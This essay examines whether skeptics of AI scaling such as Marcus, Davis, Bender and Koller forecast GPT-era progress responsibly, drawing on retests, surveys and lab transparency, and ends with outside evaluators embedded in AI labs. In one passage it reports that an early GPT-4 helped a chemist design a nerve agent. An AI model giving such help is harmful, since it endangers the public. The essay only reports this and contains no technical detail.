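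The question about forecasts comes from the argument over GPT-3, not from philosophy. Someone who predicts only vaguely may never find out that they were wrong.

### Branwen's charge against the experts

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen accuses AI experts of having authority without accountability. He writes that from 2014 to 2016, eminent researchers said that the hype was excessive, that it might bring on an "AI winter" (a collapse in funding), and that brute force could not work. In his account, they considered only the ways the new idea could fail and made no numerical predictions that could be proved wrong. He knew of few who had admitted their mistake. He compares their tone to that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb, when Britain had already started its bomb project.

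He then challenges anyone still certain that human-level AI is decades away to say whether they had predicted in writing that a model would have abilities like GPT-3's, and what specific score on what specific task would change their mind.

His best point is that if experts would have made the same reassuring remarks whether or not scaling worked, a listener learns nothing from them.

But Branwen doesn't meet the standard he sets for others. In this part of the essay he names almost none of the experts and quotes none of their forecasts, so readers can't count how many said these things or check what they denied. Believers in scaling often gave no numbers either. Amodei's memo on scaling had none, as far as he has described it.

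The surveys from 2022 are better evidence, and they support only half of the charge. Hundreds of researchers gave dates for specific milestones, so they were willing to make forecasts that could turn out wrong. But their dates were far too late, and they had no reliable way of making such forecasts.

In a footnote, Branwen compares the skeptics to Chinese emperors who dismissed Western technology. The emperors may have been right that it was of little practical use to them, but he thinks they should have admitted that they couldn't explain how it had become so good so fast, and so couldn't rule out that it would get much better. This is a fair criticism of anyone who saw GPT-2 write fluent paragraphs and couldn't explain why the next model wouldn't write better ones.

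### The best defence of the skeptics

Earlier waves of AI optimism had ended badly, and someone who had discounted every promise about AI since the 1960s would usually have been right. Funders cut back sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, after systems that looked impressive in demonstrations failed in real use. In 2015 Hinton told the *Guardian* that "thought vectors", a way of representing sentences as lists of numbers, would help give machines something like common sense, but reasoning was still unsolved five years later.

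Branwen offers a counterexample from genetics. Early whole-genome searches for the causes of traits found very little, and sober critics called the approach a failure. The researchers who had calculated how large a sample they needed were right, and results came once samples were large enough. So a record of failure is weak evidence against an approach when someone has measured how results improve with size and can say how much more is needed. Kaplan and colleagues had done this for loss, and no earlier wave of AI optimists had been able to do it for anything comparable.

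Skeptics can also argue that calling them negligent relies on hindsight. Kaplan's paper takes an afternoon to read, but it was one of thousands of machine-learning papers that year and became famous only because of later events. Branwen had read it and still gave more weight to a string of disappointing large models. Hindsight can also favor skeptics. When nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 paper unsurprising, the commenter dxu asked what he would have predicted beforehand for a model of that size, since a reader who made no prediction can't claim that the result matched it.

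The skeptics' defence is strongest on the capability claim. In mid-2020 a reader could accept every loss curve and still point, as nostalgebraist did, to test scores that had gone flat. Even a skeptic who had read everything could reasonably hold this view until around June 2022, by which time PaLM had made sudden gains on many of the tasks where smaller models had stalled.

### Gary Marcus and GPT-2

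Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that intelligence needs some built-in structure. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he treated GPT-2 as a test of that view. The model started with no grammar and no concepts of objects or time, and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. If it understood what it wrote, he would have to take seriously the idea that minds need hardly any built-in structure.

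Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stay on a topic, then gave it sentences to finish. After a prompt in which someone put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as 24. It also wrote that a person who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. On a small benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before, it scored about 20.6 percent. He concluded that the experiment had "so far" failed, and that this was a clear sign it was time to consider investing in different approaches. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), dated about three weeks after Kaplan's paper, proposed a hybrid system that would combine learning with explicit knowledge and models of how the world works, as an alternative to ever more data and computing power.

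Marcus knew the believers' view. He quoted Sutskever's claim that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. He replied that people understand Shakespeare's lines without predicting them, so comprehension must consist of interpreting what has happened in a story.

His experiment had a design flaw. To learn whether more data and computing power bring understanding, one has to compare models of different sizes, and his essay reports no such comparison. OpenAI had released all four sizes of GPT-2 by November 2019, and its paper had a chart of scores rising with size. The comparison might have shown nothing, because his questions were probably too hard for all four models. But without it he had good evidence about GPT-2 and very little about GPT-3, which is what anyone deciding where to invest needed to know about. This was mild negligence, since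 he could easily have made the comparison and was giving public advice on exactly this question.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that OpenAI had put them off indefinitely despite repeated requests for access, while making GPT-3 widely available to the media. On the page with their full results, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), they said more bluntly that the company had refused. Both accounts come from Marcus and Davis, and neither gives OpenAI's reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did get access from OpenAI, repeated the claim in 2022 and said it baffled him.

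Marcus and Davis did not have access to GPT-3, so a colleague who did, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. They had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped any that the game handled well and kept no record of them. The final collection has 157 runs of about 80 prompts, most of which were run at two settings. One setting makes GPT-3 give its most probable continuation, and the other adds some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen the prompts to be difficult.

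The magazine article printed six of the failures. In one, a host can't get a dining table through a doorway, and GPT-3 has him saw off the top half of the door. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the story turns to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Marcus and Davis marked GPT-3's answers to both prompts at the other setting as successes. There, it suggested taking the table apart, and it had the cigarette butt get stuck in the glass. The article left out these successes but linked to the full list.

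They also wrote that "a hundred times more input data" had helped GPT-3 only a bit. By their own figures, the data had grown about 11 times, from 40 gigabytes to 450. The number of parameters had grown about a hundredfold. They could not measure how much the increase had helped, because they did not run the 157 tests on GPT-2. The article also does not mention that Brown and colleagues had compared models of eight sizes. Lack of access explains the small sample, as they pointed out, but it does not explain why they left out a comparison with smaller models.

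In 2022, Alexander ran the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. He added a similar question to each, to check that OpenAI had not simply taught the model Marcus's examples. Davis and Marcus (2022) then reran the whole collection in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*.

| Prompts | First result | Result on a 2022 version of GPT-3 | Who graded the retest |
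|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Marcus's essay on GPT-2 | GPT-2 failed all nine | Between five and seven right | Astral Codex Ten |
| Six from the article on GPT-3 | GPT-3 failed all six | Four and a half right | Astral Codex Ten |
| The full collection | 71 successes in 157 runs (45%) | 40 successes in 80 runs (50%) | Davis and Marcus |

Davis and Marcus correctly objected that Alexander had tested only questions GPT-3 had previously got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. They gave an example of decline. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

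Their own retest is hardly better evidence. With samples this small, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a gain of 5 points is consistent with no improvement or with a gain of 15. They also graded strictly. One answer told a diner with no spoon to ask the waiter for one and, if there were none, to ask for a fork or a straw, and they failed it because of the fork. Even so, they reported that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly stuck to the subject.

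Marcus revised his view somewhat. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but he denied that the underlying problem had gone away.

Alexander acknowledged that Marcus might be right about that, but complained that each example Marcus gave of what these models lacked stopped being true within a year or two. This is a problem with Marcus's forecast. The 2020 articles give no score or date at which Marcus and Davis would change their minds, though they do print the exact prompts, so others could check the examples. Marcus came closer to a forecast in December 2022, when he predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish errors and invent facts. It did, and his view that readers can't simply trust what such models write has held up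 much better than his doubts about scaling.

A reader of Alexander's blog who goes by Vitor did more than either professor to meet the fourth test. In 2022 he thought image generators' trouble with complicated instructions was close to the central problem in AI, and he offered to bet on it. He and Alexander agreed on a three-year bet, and Alexander declared himself the winner in 2025.

### Emily Bender and Alexander Koller

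In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text, the form of language, cannot learn what the language means, because meaning connects text to something outside it. On their view, training on more text would not help. More evidence about scaling could not directly refute this argument.

Julian Michael, who later ran the 2022 survey of language researchers, explains Bender and Koller's thought experiment in *To Dissect an Octopus*. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, then cuts it and impersonates one of them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would give itself away when the other person asked for help with something new, such as fighting off a bear with two sticks.

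Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place, using a public website in December 2019. One of its suggestions for dealing with the bear was to punch it with a stick and run to the store. Asked five times to finish the sentence "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text.

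That forecast was testable, and it failed almost immediately. In May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented their paper, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, given worked examples, added two-digit numbers correctly every time. When Branwen tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3, it got the sums right and, after some further prompting, gave usable advice about the bear.

Michael defends them in part. He argues that the octopus was meant to make readers notice what a text predictor lacks, not as a test that a future program could pass and so refute them. He thinks Branwen's need to coax GPT-3 even supported their point, since a person asked for help with a bear needs no coaxing. But he criticizes their experiments with GPT-2. The model is built to continue a web page plausibly, and plausible web pages contain wrong sums and silly stories, so a wrong answer doesn't show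 that it couldn't have given the right one if asked in a better way.

The defence works for the theory but not for the sentence about arithmetic. Bender and Koller made a claim about all models after testing only one. It had 774 million parameters, although the full GPT-2, twice that size, had been public for a month. They should have limited the claim to the model they tested. I don't think they were negligent about GPT-3 itself, since nothing in print in early 2020 predicted when a model would learn to add.

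Skeptics can also keep any forecast from being proved wrong by changing what counts as failure. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns that seemed to need common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose it, what it would mean if a purely statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. Later models scored above 90 percent, and researchers found shortcuts in the questions, so she was partly right. Michael thinks one such reply is reasonable, but that someone who always replies this way has closed themselves off to all evidence.

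### Bowman's warning about outdated models

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, thought the problem went well beyond a few famous critics. In a 2021 paper, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, he complained that researchers kept citing the failures of old models as evidence of what current ones couldn't do. His main example was a 2017 study in which adding a distracting sentence to a passage fooled reading-comprehension systems. Those systems predated BERT and were much weaker than the best of 2021, but later papers continued to cite the result as if it described the technology in general. Bowman worried that exaggerating the weaknesses of these systems would damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for powerful ones.

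Some of this was hard to avoid while OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3, because academics can study only the models they can get. But even a researcher with little access can easily state which model failed and when, and one who leaves that out has misled readers.

In a note to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen suggested correcting for the delay by assuming that a free service with no login is at least two years behind the best unpublished work, a paid service more than a year behind, and a newly published paper more than six months behind. These are guesses from 2020, and the gaps have probably changed since. The habit is still good, because a skeptic who applied it would have treated every failure they saw as evidence about an older model.

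### What insiders owed to outsiders

Marcus and Davis called OpenAI's refusal to let them test GPT-3 a serious breach of scientific ethics, pointing to the company's name and its nonprofit parent. In Goldberg's view, much depends on the role a lab has taken on. Scientists who publish results expect critics to be able to check them, but a software company's customers don't. In 2020 OpenAI published papers and also sold access to its model, so both the company and its critics had a case.

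Nobody could reasonably demand access to the models in every case. An early version of GPT-4 helped a chemist design a nerve agent, which was enough to justify some secrecy. But a lab that keeps secrets has less right to blame people for doubting it. An outsider who had no view on GPT-4 in the winter of 2022 fails none of the four tests.

Labs could easily have given outsiders better evidence. OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's programming ability before training finished, but published them only when it released the model, so readers had to take its word for the timing. It could have posted a digital fingerprint of the forecast file when it registered them. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a single character of the file. Readers could later have used it to confirm that the forecasts came first, and it would have revealed nothing about the model in the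 meantime.

Outsiders must still decide how far to believe claims they can't check. Branwen's point about the experts applies equally to executives. A claim is stronger evidence the more likely the person is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a lab's unreleased model is a major advance, and the chief executive says it is. If he would say so 95 percent of the time when it's true and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise only to 28 percent. If instead a known critic with no stake tries the model and says the same, and would do so half the time if it's true but only 5 percent of the time if it isn't, the estimate should rise from 20 to 71 percent. This is why the conversions of Gates and Bubeck are more informative than enthusiasm from OpenAI's staff, although Gates was close to Microsoft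 and Bubeck worked there.

The numbers are invented, but they also show how testimony can mislead. Suppose the lab shows its model to 20 such critics and only the impressed ones speak in public. Even if the model is no great leap, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will be impressed. A listener who hears from a single impressed critic should then fall back to about 28 percent confidence that the model is a great leap. That critic's testimony is worth much more if the unimpressed are equally free to talk.

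### Outside assessors inside the labs

Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 partly achieve this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access much like an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that examined GPT-4 before its release. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

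A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four outside groups that will work inside the company: METR; Apollo Research, a safety lab; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is much closer access than the Alignment Research Center had to GPT-4 in 2022. The freedom to publish unwelcome findings matters most, because if METR is free to report that a model is unimpressive or that a safety claim is false, its report that a claim is true deserves weight.

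The limits are the ones that would have hurt outsiders most in the past. A lab is likely to call model size and training compute confidential, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and McAleese had to guess at both. Delays matter too, because OpenAI's staff were roughly four to seven months ahead of the public on most of the results that mattered, and a delay of a few months could use up that whole lead. The comparison with bank examiners is also generous, since a bank can't choose or refuse its examiners. All four of OpenAI's assessors specialise in testing or understanding AI systems, and neither company has announced a place for an outspoken skeptic of scaling such as Marcus.

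Still, the agreements change what a skeptic can be expected to know. In late 2022, an outsider who doubted the rumours about the next model had no independent source to consult. Assessors' reports are now available, so someone who doesn't read them before writing about what unreleased models can't do has less excuse.
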